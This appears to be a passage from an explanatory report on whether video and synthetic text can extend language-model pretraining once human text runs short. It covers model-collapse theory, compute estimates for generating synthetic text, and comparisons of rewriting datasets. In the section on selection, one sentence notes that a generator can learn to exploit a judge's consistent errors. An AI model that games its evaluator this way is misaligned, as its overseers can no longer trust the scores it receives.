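A model trained only on images scored 53.2, so the first 10 million clips seem to have been very useful. After that, using five times as many clips and training five times as long added only 0.7 points in total. On the same data, the largest model scored more than nine points higher than the smallest. The team interprets these results as consistent improvement with scale, which is fair, but adding video helped much less than using a bigger model.

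Results showed less sign of levelling off when video frames were used as separate pictures. Increasing training from 31 million to 300 million captioned frames raised a small model's success at finding the right picture for a description from 27% to 56%. A model trained on the same number of pictures from DataComp, a web image collection, reached 45%. However, the model trained on frames scored 24% at naming the main object in a photograph, against 50% for the DataComp model.

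Much of that second gap comes from the captions. Trained on 128 million pictures with their original web captions, the DataComp model named 40% of objects correctly. When the team replaced those captions with ones from its own pipeline, the figure dropped to 23%, close to the 19% for video frames. The people who captioned the web images had often named the exact object shown, while the captioning model had not. A developer who relies on generated captions for video would lose the same kind of detail.

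Hochlehnert and colleagues also provide limited evidence on repetition. They extended training on the 10 million captioned sounds from 30 million samples to 110 million, or from three passes to eleven. The two smaller models got worse by about three points each, while the two larger ones improved by 0.5 and 1.9 points. Lovelace and colleagues found the opposite for text, where repetition harmed larger models sooner, but the four models trained on sounds all had fewer than 450 million parameters.

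None of the models in this study generates text, so the results apply only to matching and recognition. The team lists the lack of tests with generative models as a limitation.

### Larger runs and the missing experiment

Emu3 and Emu3.5 are two of the better-known attempts to train one model on images, video and text together. Emu3 is a single network trained from scratch on interleaved tokens of all three, and Emu3.5 continued this approach with a large collection of interleaved pictures and text. These projects show that next-token prediction can work for all of these kinds of data in one model, but not whether the visual data improved the model's handling of text. Testing that requires training a matching model without the visual data, and few developers want to pay for a second large run just for comparison.

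The leading closed developers could best afford such a comparison, but none has published one. Moonshot's experiments for Kimi K2.5 varied when visual data entered training, but every version included some. No public study from 2026 appears to measure transfer from video to text at a larger scale than the trillion-token runs in *Beyond Language Modeling*, whose models used 1.5 billion parameters per token. A larger model might learn things from video that such small ones can't. In *More Than Seeing*, for instance, the models trained on real images solved none of the longer Blocksworld puzzles at 590 million active parameters or fewer. At 3 billion, the model trained on real images solved 16.6% of them, and its counterpart solved 13.0%.

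*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), from a group led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that models trained on images of document pages did consistently better than models trained on text from the same documents. Text extraction loses figures, equations and page layout, which a model trained on the images can use. If this encouraging result carries over to video, the most useful footage for a language model would be lectures, slides and screen recordings, where the picture contains written information that the speaker never reads out, but there is much less of this footage than there is video on YouTube as a whole.

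A direct test would train four models on the same text and give each the same amount of extra compute, spent on different data: video, the same video with its frames shuffled, blank tokens, or a second pass through the text. Comparing the video model with the other three would show, in that order, whether motion matters, whether the pictures help beyond the effect of extra compute, and whether video is worth using when the goal is better text. If each model were the size of Chinchilla and trained on 1.4 trillion text tokens plus 1.4 trillion extra tokens, the four runs together would take about three-quarters of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3-70B.

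## What theory says about training on generated data

Synthetic text has no fixed stock, so its possible volume depends on the computing available to write it. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, a third of what training on a token takes. A generator with 3 billion parameters and a budget of 10^25 operations could therefore write:

10^25 ÷ (2 × 3 billion) ≈ 1,700 trillion tokens

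That is more than three times Epoch's estimate of the raw text on the public web, and generating it would take about 1.6 times the computing Meta used to train Llama 3-70B. Tramel roughly estimates that a generator of this size costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would put the total at about $25 million to $60 million.

Tramel also works through a more realistic case, in which a developer generates 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens:

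- Writing: 2 × 12 billion × 1.9 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 operations
- Training: 6 × 8 billion × 6.3 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^23 operations

In Tramel's example, writing the text takes about 15% as much compute as the training. This leaves out the compute for reading, which matters if the generator is rewriting existing documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) counts four operations per parameter for each rewritten token, twice as many as for writing alone. At that rate, generation would take about 30% as much compute as training, and the 3-billion-parameter generator would produce about 830 trillion tokens.

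Rewriting takes more compute for a developer at the frontier, who may have no better rewriter than a model as large as the one in training. Each rewritten token then takes ten operations per parameter, four to produce and six to train on. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who used only rewritten text could train on 40% fewer tokens than one who used only human text. That reduction is substantial but still allows far more text than the web contains, so the limit on synthetic data is how much a model can learn from it.

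### Whether generated text can contain anything new

Sceptics argue that a model can only pass on what it has already learned. The blog post *on ai scaling* summarises this as "perpetual motion machines are not allowed in statistics." If a model learns chess from the moves of players rated 2000, its own moves will approach that standard, and a successor trained on those moves won't play any better.

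The formal version is the data processing inequality, a standard result about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be whatever the model should learn about the world, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training uses no information about X except what is in D, then:

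I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

If that model writes the entire training corpus for a successor, the same inequality applies, so the successor has at most as much information about X as the first model. Random sampling makes the generated text more varied, but random numbers contain no information about the world.

Prompts count as data here. If a prompt includes a report that the model was not trained on, the output can contain facts from that report. A generator from another company can also pass on information from that company's private data. A developer that has already trained its best model on all the text it can get has neither source of new information, so the argument is strongest against using synthetic data to get past the data ceiling.

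The proof is sound, but it holds only if no outside information enters the process. It also sets a limit only on how much a model could know. Real models learn much less than their data contains, so generated text could still help them learn more.

In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued on more practical grounds in AI Snake Oil that developers were not using synthetic data to increase the volume of training data, and could not do so. The uses they knew of filled specific gaps in areas such as mathematics, code and languages with little written text. Nvidia's newly released Nemotron 340B, a model for generating synthetic data, was meant mainly for alignment (training models to behave as intended). Narayanan and Kapoor thought "mindless generation" was unlikely to have the same effect as more high-quality human text.

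They were right about the uses they surveyed, but developers have since added large amounts of synthetic text to training corpora, such as Trinity Large's. Whether those tokens can substitute for new human text is still disputed.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text could also do harm. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", which happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and later models produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

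A simple example of the mechanism starts with ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The sample's mean and variance define a new normal distribution, ten numbers are drawn from that one, and the process repeats. The standard estimate of variance is correct on average, but its errors multiply over successive rounds rather than cancel out. If the variance falls by half in one round and rises by half in the next, it ends at 0.75 of its starting value.

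With M numbers per round, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(M − 1) per round on average. The table shows the resulting typical variance, calculated as a geometric mean.

| Numbers drawn per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.00001 | effectively 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

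Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sample size, the variance eventually reaches zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts, and nothing corrects it.

Rare facts can disappear within a few generations, even though training corpora contain trillions of tokens and no developer plans a thousand generations. In the table, the relevant sample size for a rare fact is the number of times it appears. Suppose a fact appears in one document per million, and each model writes a million documents for its successor. Even if every model reproduces its training data's frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch omits the fact, and then no later model can recover it. The chance that the fact is lost rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact that starts with a hundred copies would almost certainly survive all ten.

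Finite samples are the main cause of collapse in this account. Shumailov and colleagues name two other causes that would remain even with unlimited samples: the model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training method may fail to find the best fit.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Its predictions got worse, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. In one example without that original data, the ninth generation continued a passage about church towers by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

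The theorem applies only if each generation discards all earlier data, and no major developer is known to do that. Developers keep their human text, and much of their synthetic text is human documents that a model has rewritten. The closest case in practice happens by accident, when a new web crawl picks up unlabelled text from earlier models. Even then, developers still have older human text if they keep their archives.

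### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers add generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. Their theorem concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from all the earlier data plus T new examples, with answers that the previous model supplied and with fresh noise. After n generations, the expected error is:

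error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's data is added to the earlier data, generation n contributes only 1/n of the total. Squaring its effect on the error gives 1/n², and the sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) shows that if each generation replaces the data instead, the multiplier is n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case where each generation discards the old data but generates a larger dataset than the last. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

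| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with ever more synthetic data | Add to the existing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Generating more text slows the damage but does not stop it. Keeping the original data does.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound from linear regression to other statistical models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for maximum likelihood, the principle behind language model training. It shows that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, provided that the number of examples per generation grows slightly with the number of generations. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse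 arbitrarily quickly even though the original data is still in the training set.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models of up to 125 million parameters. Loss rose with each generation of models when they replaced the earlier data with generated data, and stayed level or fell when they added generated data to it. Their "real" data, which stood in for human text, was itself a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

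The regression theorem is good evidence that synthetic text need not ruin a model, but it gives no reason to expect synthetic text to extend scaling. The multiplier in the last column never falls below 1, so the generated data never reduces the error. If each generation had added the same amount of new human data instead, the error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value by generation 100.

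Developers keep the original data, which meets the theorem's main condition. But the theorem also requires that random noise be the only source of error, and language models make systematic errors too. If a generator repeats a popular misconception every time the subject comes up, more samples won't cancel it out.

### When the errors are systematic

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed systematic errors and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They too used linear regression, but their synthetic examples come from a source whose answers follow the wrong rule. In the simplest case, with many examples and the same noise in both sources, the error is approximately:

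error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic and real answers. As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero but the second remains, so more data eventually stops helping unless the synthetic share also shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues say this can happen with a synthetic share "as little as 1%".

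That is true, but the size of the effect depends heavily on p. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, and a share of 40% leaves 0.16. With the 1% share, the permanent error becomes the larger part of the total error only after 10,000 examples per weight. With the 40% share, that happens after about six. Regression examples aren't comparable with tokens, so these numbers can't be used to predict when a language model would stop improving, but they show that 1% is a much smaller problem than 40%.

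Dohmatob's and Gerstgrasser's results seem to contradict each other because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data stops reducing the error. By the second definition, even the reassuring last column of the table above shows collapse, since the error levels off while the dataset keeps growing.

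The theorem also lets the amount of real data grow without limit, so it compares a mixture with an endless supply of human text. A developer who is running out of text instead has to choose between a fixed amount of human data alone and the same data plus synthetic data. With ten real examples per weight and noise of 1, the formula gives an error of about 0.1 for real data alone. Adding an equal number of synthetic examples changes the error to 0.05 + 0.25c², which is an improvement if c² is below about 0.2. With a thousand real examples per weight, c² would have to be below about 0.002. So fairly poor synthetic data can help when human data is scarce, but the accuracy needed rises as the amount of human data grows.

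Some of the assumptions fit current practice. Synthetic text makes up a substantial and fairly stable share of several corpora, about 40% in the cases of Phi-4 and probably Trinity Large. Others fit less well:

- The regression can't tell which examples are synthetic, whereas a language model can often recognise generated text by its style and might learn to treat it as a separate genre.
- The errors in the theorem concern the answers themselves, but a careful paraphrase of a web page differs from it mostly in wording.
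- The theorem measures how well a model matches the real data, and developers don't always want that. A model that wrote code exactly as well as the average web page would disappoint them.

The theory also predicts that flawed synthetic data often harms larger models more, because they can fit the flaws more closely, though this trend can reverse when a model is very large relative to its data. Tests with small GPT-2 models on children's stories partly support the theory. Models trained on synthetic stories improved more slowly as training data increased, but Dohmatob and colleagues expected the full plateau to appear only with further scaling.

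### Putting the human text last

Li and Zou (2026) show in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that the permanent error depends on the order of the data. They analysed stochastic gradient descent, the method on which language model training is based, with each example used once. When they mixed real and synthetic examples at random, the permanent error was proportional to p², as Dohmatob and colleagues had found. When all the synthetic examples came before the real ones, the error fell to zero as both datasets grew, even with the same synthetic share.

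When synthetic and real data are mixed, every batch of synthetic examples pulls the model back towards the wrong rule. If the synthetic data comes first, it affects only where training on real data starts, and enough real data removes the effect. Li and Zou derive an exact condition for when the synthetic stage is worthwhile: it must leave the model with a smaller expected error than an untrained model would have after the same training on real data.

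The condition is easy to check for a model with a single weight. Suppose the correct value is 1 and an untrained model starts at 0, so its squared error is 1. Synthetic training moves the weight to 1.3 on average, with a variance of 0.01 between runs, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10. Training on real data then shrinks the error from either starting point by the same factor, so the synthetic stage has removed 90% of the error that comes from the starting point. If the synthetic data had moved the weight to 2.1 instead, the squared error would have risen above 1 and the synthetic stage would have done harm.

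In a model with many weights, training on real data corrects common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly. The model would soon see evidence against a false statement about a well-known city, but a false statement about an obscure village might go uncorrected through the whole stage of training on human data. This is a particular concern because a generator is also most likely to be wrong about rare facts.

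The theorem assumes that both kinds of data contain the same inputs and differ only in their answers, and it too concerns linear models. Developers often do the opposite of what it implies and save some kinds of synthetic data for the end of pretraining or for post-training. That may be reasonable, because those stages aim to make a model's output differ from ordinary web text. But developers who want synthetic text to replace missing human text have a good reason, given the theorem, to test using it early in training.

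### Why restating a fact can help

None of these results explains why a paraphrase of a document already in the corpus would be useful. The data processing inequality implies that the paraphrase adds no information. A learner with unlimited computing power would indeed gain nothing from it, because it would work out everything that follows from a sentence after reading it once.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures of information fail for real learners because they ignore how much computation is required. Their main example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules and the learning program have short descriptions, so by the usual measures the finished system contains almost no information beyond them. Yet it plays better than any person and needs megabytes to store what it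 learned.

Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with a given computing budget can extract from a dataset. Of all the programs that can run within the budget, one gives the shortest total description of the dataset, counting both the program and the details it fails to predict. The dataset's epiplexity is the length of that program, and the unpredicted details are noise for that learner.

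Researchers tested the idea by training language models to predict the output of three simple programs that repeatedly update a row of 64 black or white cells. The programs were almost equally short and ran for the same number of steps. The models learned the first quickly because it produced a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on the second, whose output looked random to them. On the third, they kept improving with more computing power because the output had structure that took time to learn. Computation can evidently create something worth learning, but it can also produce a lot of text that teaches models nothing.

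The chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues is closer to rewriting. They gave models the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same information, but with enough computing, models extracted more structure from the second, because working back from a position to the moves requires a better understanding of the board. The researchers caution that extracting more structure doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

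They also suggest that useful transformations should be hard to reverse. By that standard, replacing words with synonyms adds little, while solving a problem in full or drawing out the consequences of a report adds more. Yet even simple paraphrase can help because of how language models learn. One of Tramel's slides has the sentence "In 2019, California generated about 285 TWh of electricity," followed by the share that came from solar power. A model trained on that sentence is trained to predict the number from the state and the year, but not to predict the state from the number or to answer a question about California's solar output. Different versions of the sentence can train it to do those things.

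Training on the original text again is a poor substitute for training on a new rephrasing, because the model can increasingly predict the exact wording from memory. This fits Chai and Xiong's finding that text loses value as a model trains on it repeatedly. According to Tramel, Moonshot found that ten different rephrasings, each used once, worked at least as well as one rephrasing used ten times.

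A generator can also combine information from several documents. Yang et al. (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, point out that ordinary training teaches a model how words relate within a document but largely misses how documents relate to each other. Examples in the paper's 2025 version include a novel and its screenplay, and a research paper and the code that implements it. Yang et al. train a generator on such connections and have it write new documents around ideas it finds in existing ones. All the information was already in the corpus, but a model that read each document separately might never have connected it.

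Rewriting a corpus can't add a fact that the corpus omits, unless the generator learned that fact elsewhere. Its main use is therefore to get more out of human text, and it should help most where a model has learned little from the original. The theory doesn't predict how many useful versions a document can yield, so researchers have to measure that by experiment.

### What selection adds

Generated text can also gain information after a model has written it, if someone or something outside the model decides which pieces to keep. Li and colleagues add this to their inequality as an outside signal, S:

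I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The new term is the information about the world that the signal adds beyond the training data. A person marking answers right or wrong adds some, as does a laboratory test of a proposed molecule. The generator produces varied candidates, and the signal is used to select among them. Both are needed, because random variation doesn't identify which candidates are good, and selection requires more than one candidate.

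A yes-or-no verdict on a generated solution carries at most one bit of information, and less if the answer is predictable. If a generator solves a certain kind of problem once in 16 attempts, the verdicts average about a third of a bit each. Selection can still be powerful because the model has already written the correct solution, which may be thousands of tokens long, and the verdict only has to identify it.

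Read strictly, the inequality doesn't explain why the most successful verifiers help. A proof checker follows fixed rules, and if those rules are in the training data, its verdicts add no information in the usual sense, because a learner with unlimited computation could work them out itself. The checker helps because a real model can't, which is the same reason Finzi and colleagues give for AlphaZero's success. Human ratings and experiments add information about the world, so they are needed when the data lacks facts about it. Proof checkers and program tests mainly supply the results of computation, which can improve a model's mathematics or code.

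The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer itself. When they repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer responses each time until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses had not changed. A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones build up, and a generator can learn to exploit them.

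Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this kind of improvement was possible. They regarded self-play in Go as a spectacular success for synthetic data and thought the approach might work for code, where programs can generate and check examples. But they expected such fields to be exceptions, because open-ended tasks such as translation have no equivalent of winning a game.

Strict selection also discards much of the apparently unlimited supply of generated data. If a developer keeps one attempt in 16, the 1,700 trillion tokens from the 3-billion-parameter generator shrink to about 100 trillion, and many of those may come from solutions to problems the model could already solve.

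## Experiments in which human text is plentiful

Researchers have tried to measure how much generated text helps by training similar models on the same number of tokens, some on web text alone and some on a mix of web and generated text. Most of these experiments had enough web text for every model. The results therefore show whether generated text is better than ordinary web text, but they show only indirectly whether it can make up for a shortage of web text.

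### Two recipes

One way to generate pretraining text is to ask a model for a new document on a given topic. A model asked to explain to school students why bread rises might write: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Stretchy strands of gluten trap the gas." It might add an exercise about dough left in a cold kitchen. People in the field call this textbook-style data, and its facts come from what the model learned in training.

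The other way is to rewrite an existing web page. A shop listing might read, "GREAT TENT!! sleeps 4, 3.2kg, NO returns on sale items." The generator could turn this into "The tent sleeps four people and weighs 3.2 kilograms," or into a question about the tent's weight and its answer. The facts come from the page, so the generator needs much less stored knowledge.

Microsoft popularized textbook-style data in 2023 with Phi-1. According to Tramel, the model had only 1.3 billion parameters but solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, about as many as models ten times its size. Its successor, Phi-2, used about 250 billion tokens of synthetic text and filtered web pages. Cosmopedia, an open attempt to reproduce the approach, has over 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, but its second version has only about 27 billion tokens. Tramel thinks the approach can't reach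 trillions of tokens because nobody can list everything a model should know.

Rewriting web pages avoids that problem because the pages supply the topics. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to restate web pages in four styles. At the same training compute, adding the rewritten text lowered perplexity by more than 10% on average across parts of the Pile. Maini and colleagues attribute the gains to cleaner text and to styles closer to those of the tests. Tramel puts the training speed-up at about threefold. Nvidia then rewrote far more text for Nemotron-CC, which has 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, about 70 times as many as Cosmopedia.

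Some newer datasets combine the two recipes. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that a model generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. That is about 1.4 million tokens per article, so a small amount of human text can yield a very large volume of synthetic text.

### A comparison of over 1,000 models

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the two recipes under the same conditions. The team, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text from it:

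- web pages rewritten as clear, Wikipedia-style articles
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- textbooks of ten chapters each

The main measure was loss on held-out English text from Wikipedia and from 14 parts of the Pile, including books, court opinions and medical papers.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten text only | No clear advantage, and a disadvantage for larger models |
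| One-third rewritten | Same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens, at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rewritten | Similar to one-third, but slightly worse than it for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a lead that shrinks for larger models |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |

The team trained about 400 of the models to find the best share of synthetic text. For Wikipedia-style rewriting, the best share was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The shares listed for this search include none between 20% and 50%, so 30% is only a rough figure, though the main runs with one-third rewritten text support it.

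The generation method probably explains much of the textbooks' weakness. The Mistral model first wrote an outline based on a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline without access to the page. One sample outline is for a ten-chapter textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, with the team's roster as an appendix, and a 7-billion-parameter model has to invent much of such a book.

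Rewriting can also introduce errors. One web page in the samples advertises a car part with 100% more cooling area than the original. In the question-and-answer version, the question is how much cooling area the original part has, and the answer is that it has 100% more than the original part.

Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. They saw no degradation from rewritten text but consider the textbook results largely consistent with collapse theory. The textbook results fit the theory only in part. Dohmatob and colleagues predicted that flawed synthetic data does the most harm when there is a lot of data, but the mixture that was one-third textbooks did worse than web text in short runs and better in long ones. That mixture's lead shrank in larger models, which fits the theory better. Each model learned from only one round of generated text, so the experiment didn't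 test the repeated training that Shumailov and colleagues studied.

### What the speed-up depends on

Hardly any developer trains on unfiltered text, so a speed-up of 5 to 10 times over unfiltered Common Crawl is less impressive than it sounds. An overlapping team (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary cleaning in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl, 14 of them filtered and nine partly or wholly synthetic. Removing exact duplicates discarded only 17% of the text, but they estimate that this cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Another of their comparisons implies a factor of about 30, which would still be a bigger saving than the one from rewriting.

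These estimates are unreliable because they come from extending fitted curves. For text without exact duplicates, the fit puts the lowest possible loss at 0.05. A model with that loss would give the correct next token a probability of about 95%, which isn't believable for ordinary English.

The same weakness affects a hopeful result from the earlier study, in which Kang and colleagues estimated that nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower minimum loss than web text alone. If so, adding synthetic text would let models reach losses that no amount of web text alone could. But in the fits by Ardalani and colleagues, the minimum is 1.42 for web text, 1.41 with one-third questions and answers, and 1.53 with two-thirds. The two teams used different test sets, and neither set of fits is precise enough to show whether synthetic text lowers the minimum.

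Ardalani and colleagues also found that changes in text quality alter the exponents of the scaling law as well as its constants. The curves for different datasets cross as a result, so the best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one. At the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. Mixing human and synthetic text beat using either alone, but the best share changed with scale. Finding that a 30% share works at 3 billion parameters is therefore only weak evidence that it would work for a model a hundred times larger.

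### BeyondWeb

BeyondWeb, a rewriting method from DatologyAI, has the biggest reported speed-up over another synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells the data-curation platform behind this research, so it has a commercial interest in good results. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI Team, 2025) compares BeyondWeb with four alternatives. One is RedPajama, an open web dataset with little filtering. The other three each mix 60% RedPajama with 40% synthetic text, which is either Cosmopedia, question-and-answer rewriting in the style of Maini and colleagues, or the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 14 benchmarks.

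| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, synthetic part | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, or 7.7 times faster. It matched the Nemotron-CC model's after 66.2 billion tokens, or 2.7 times faster. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the text. When Tramel includes it, the saving over RedPajama falls to about sixfold with an 8-billion-parameter generator and sevenfold with a 3-billion-parameter one.

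The comparison favours BeyondWeb in two ways. DatologyAI started from a carefully selected part of DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, while the question-and-answer text came from RedPajama. Some of the gap therefore comes from better source pages rather than better rewriting. Cosmopedia was also too small for the longest run, since filling 40% of a trillion tokens would have required repeating its 27 billion tokens about 15 times. Nemotron-CC is a fairer comparison because its synthetic part also came from selected pages and was large enough to use without repetition.

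DatologyAI credits much of the gain to variety. Training on a single format, such as questions and answers, gave an early lead over RedPajama that then flattened, while the lead from BeyondWeb's many formats kept growing. Matching the style of the tests seems to matter less. When the team raised the share of human-written conversations in RedPajama from under 4% to 50%, the average score rose by only 0.9 points.

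### Other tests of rewriting

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison from a group led by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The group generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. They tested eight older rewriting prompts, including five from Nemotron-CC, and four new ones. In these runs, half the tokens were rewritten pages from the top-rated part of FineWeb, another web dataset, and half were original pages from it. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

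| Training data | Score |
| --- | --- |
| FineWeb, top-rated pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM only | 13.8 |
| Nemotron-CC prompt: varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Other four Nemotron-CC prompts | 11.8 to 13.2 |
| New prompts: tutorials, question lists, tables, maths problems | 14.3 to 15.3 |

Seven of the eight older rewriting prompts raised the score by more than a point over FineWeb, the source of the rewritten pages, though often by less than switching to a better web dataset would have. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most older forms of rewriting offer little beyond well-filtered web text, which is true compared with DCLM but not with FineWeb.

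The new formats also have an advantage on benchmarks, because tables followed by questions closely resemble benchmark questions. With the best generator, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, a reading test. That gain alone raises the average across the 12 benchmarks by about 1.6 points. The generator's four formats together led DCLM by an average of 2.8 points. Models trained on the new formats did slightly worse than the DCLM model on two common-sense tests. The researchers warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test.

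*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an outside test of Nemotron-CC in which human and synthetic text performed almost equally. To decide which part of the dataset to use late in training, the developers of an 8-billion-parameter model continued training it for 10 billion tokens on human text, on questions and answers generated from the same documents, or on both. The average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The developers chose the human text, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

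Researchers also disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The results probably differ because Kang's group measured loss on human writing, which favours training on human writing, while Niklaus's group used benchmark questions. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share was about 12.5% for a model of 3 billion parameters and 25% for one of 6 billion. But 25% was the largest share tried for the bigger model, so its best share may be higher. In all these experiments, a mixture worked better than synthetic text alone.

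### Whether the generator supplies the knowledge

A small model trained on generated text could improve because the text contains facts from a stronger model. A leading developer couldn't rely on this because it has no stronger model to draw on. If these facts were the main cause of the improvement, better generators should produce better training text. Three groups have tested this prediction using models that rewrite existing text.

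| Study | Generators, by number of parameters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3: 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better than 8 billion, and worse for Wikipedia-style text |
| DatologyAI | Llama 3: 1, 3 and 8 billion | Scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3: 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Scores of 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8 |

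The groups found that making the generator larger stops helping at different sizes, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and none found a clear gain beyond 8 billion. General ability didn't predict the results either. DatologyAI compared four generators from different developers, and OLMo-2-7B produced the best training text despite having the lowest benchmark scores.

The variety of synthetic text may matter more than the skill of the model that writes it. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of the same size to turn web pages into maths problems. Qwen3 followed the format every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Yet SmolLM2's text was better for training, and it was also more varied. Of 1,000 outputs from Qwen3, 115 began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

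DatologyAI also tested whether the gain comes from summarising, which packs more information into each token. It had an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages and used the summaries as half of the training data for another model. That model scored about 47%, roughly the same as with Cosmopedia and 1.2 points above a model that read the same web pages twice, while BeyondWeb reached 50.4%. Summarising can therefore explain Cosmopedia's gain in this test, but only about a quarter of BeyondWeb's.

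None of this fully rules out copying. Even the small generators had learned from far more text than the models they helped to train, which were trained on about 20 billion tokens in most of these tests. A generator with 1 billion parameters can still contain information that such a model hasn't learned. A cleaner test would train the generator and the new model on the same human text.

### Faster training and the data ceiling

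Most of these experiments measure how few tokens a model needs to reach a loss or score that web text alone can also reach. Needing fewer tokens saves compute, but a developer who has already used all the good human text wants a lower loss than that text has given so far. To show that generated text can provide this, an experiment has to fix the amount of human text, train the comparison model on it for as many passes as help, and then check whether adding generated text lowers the loss further.

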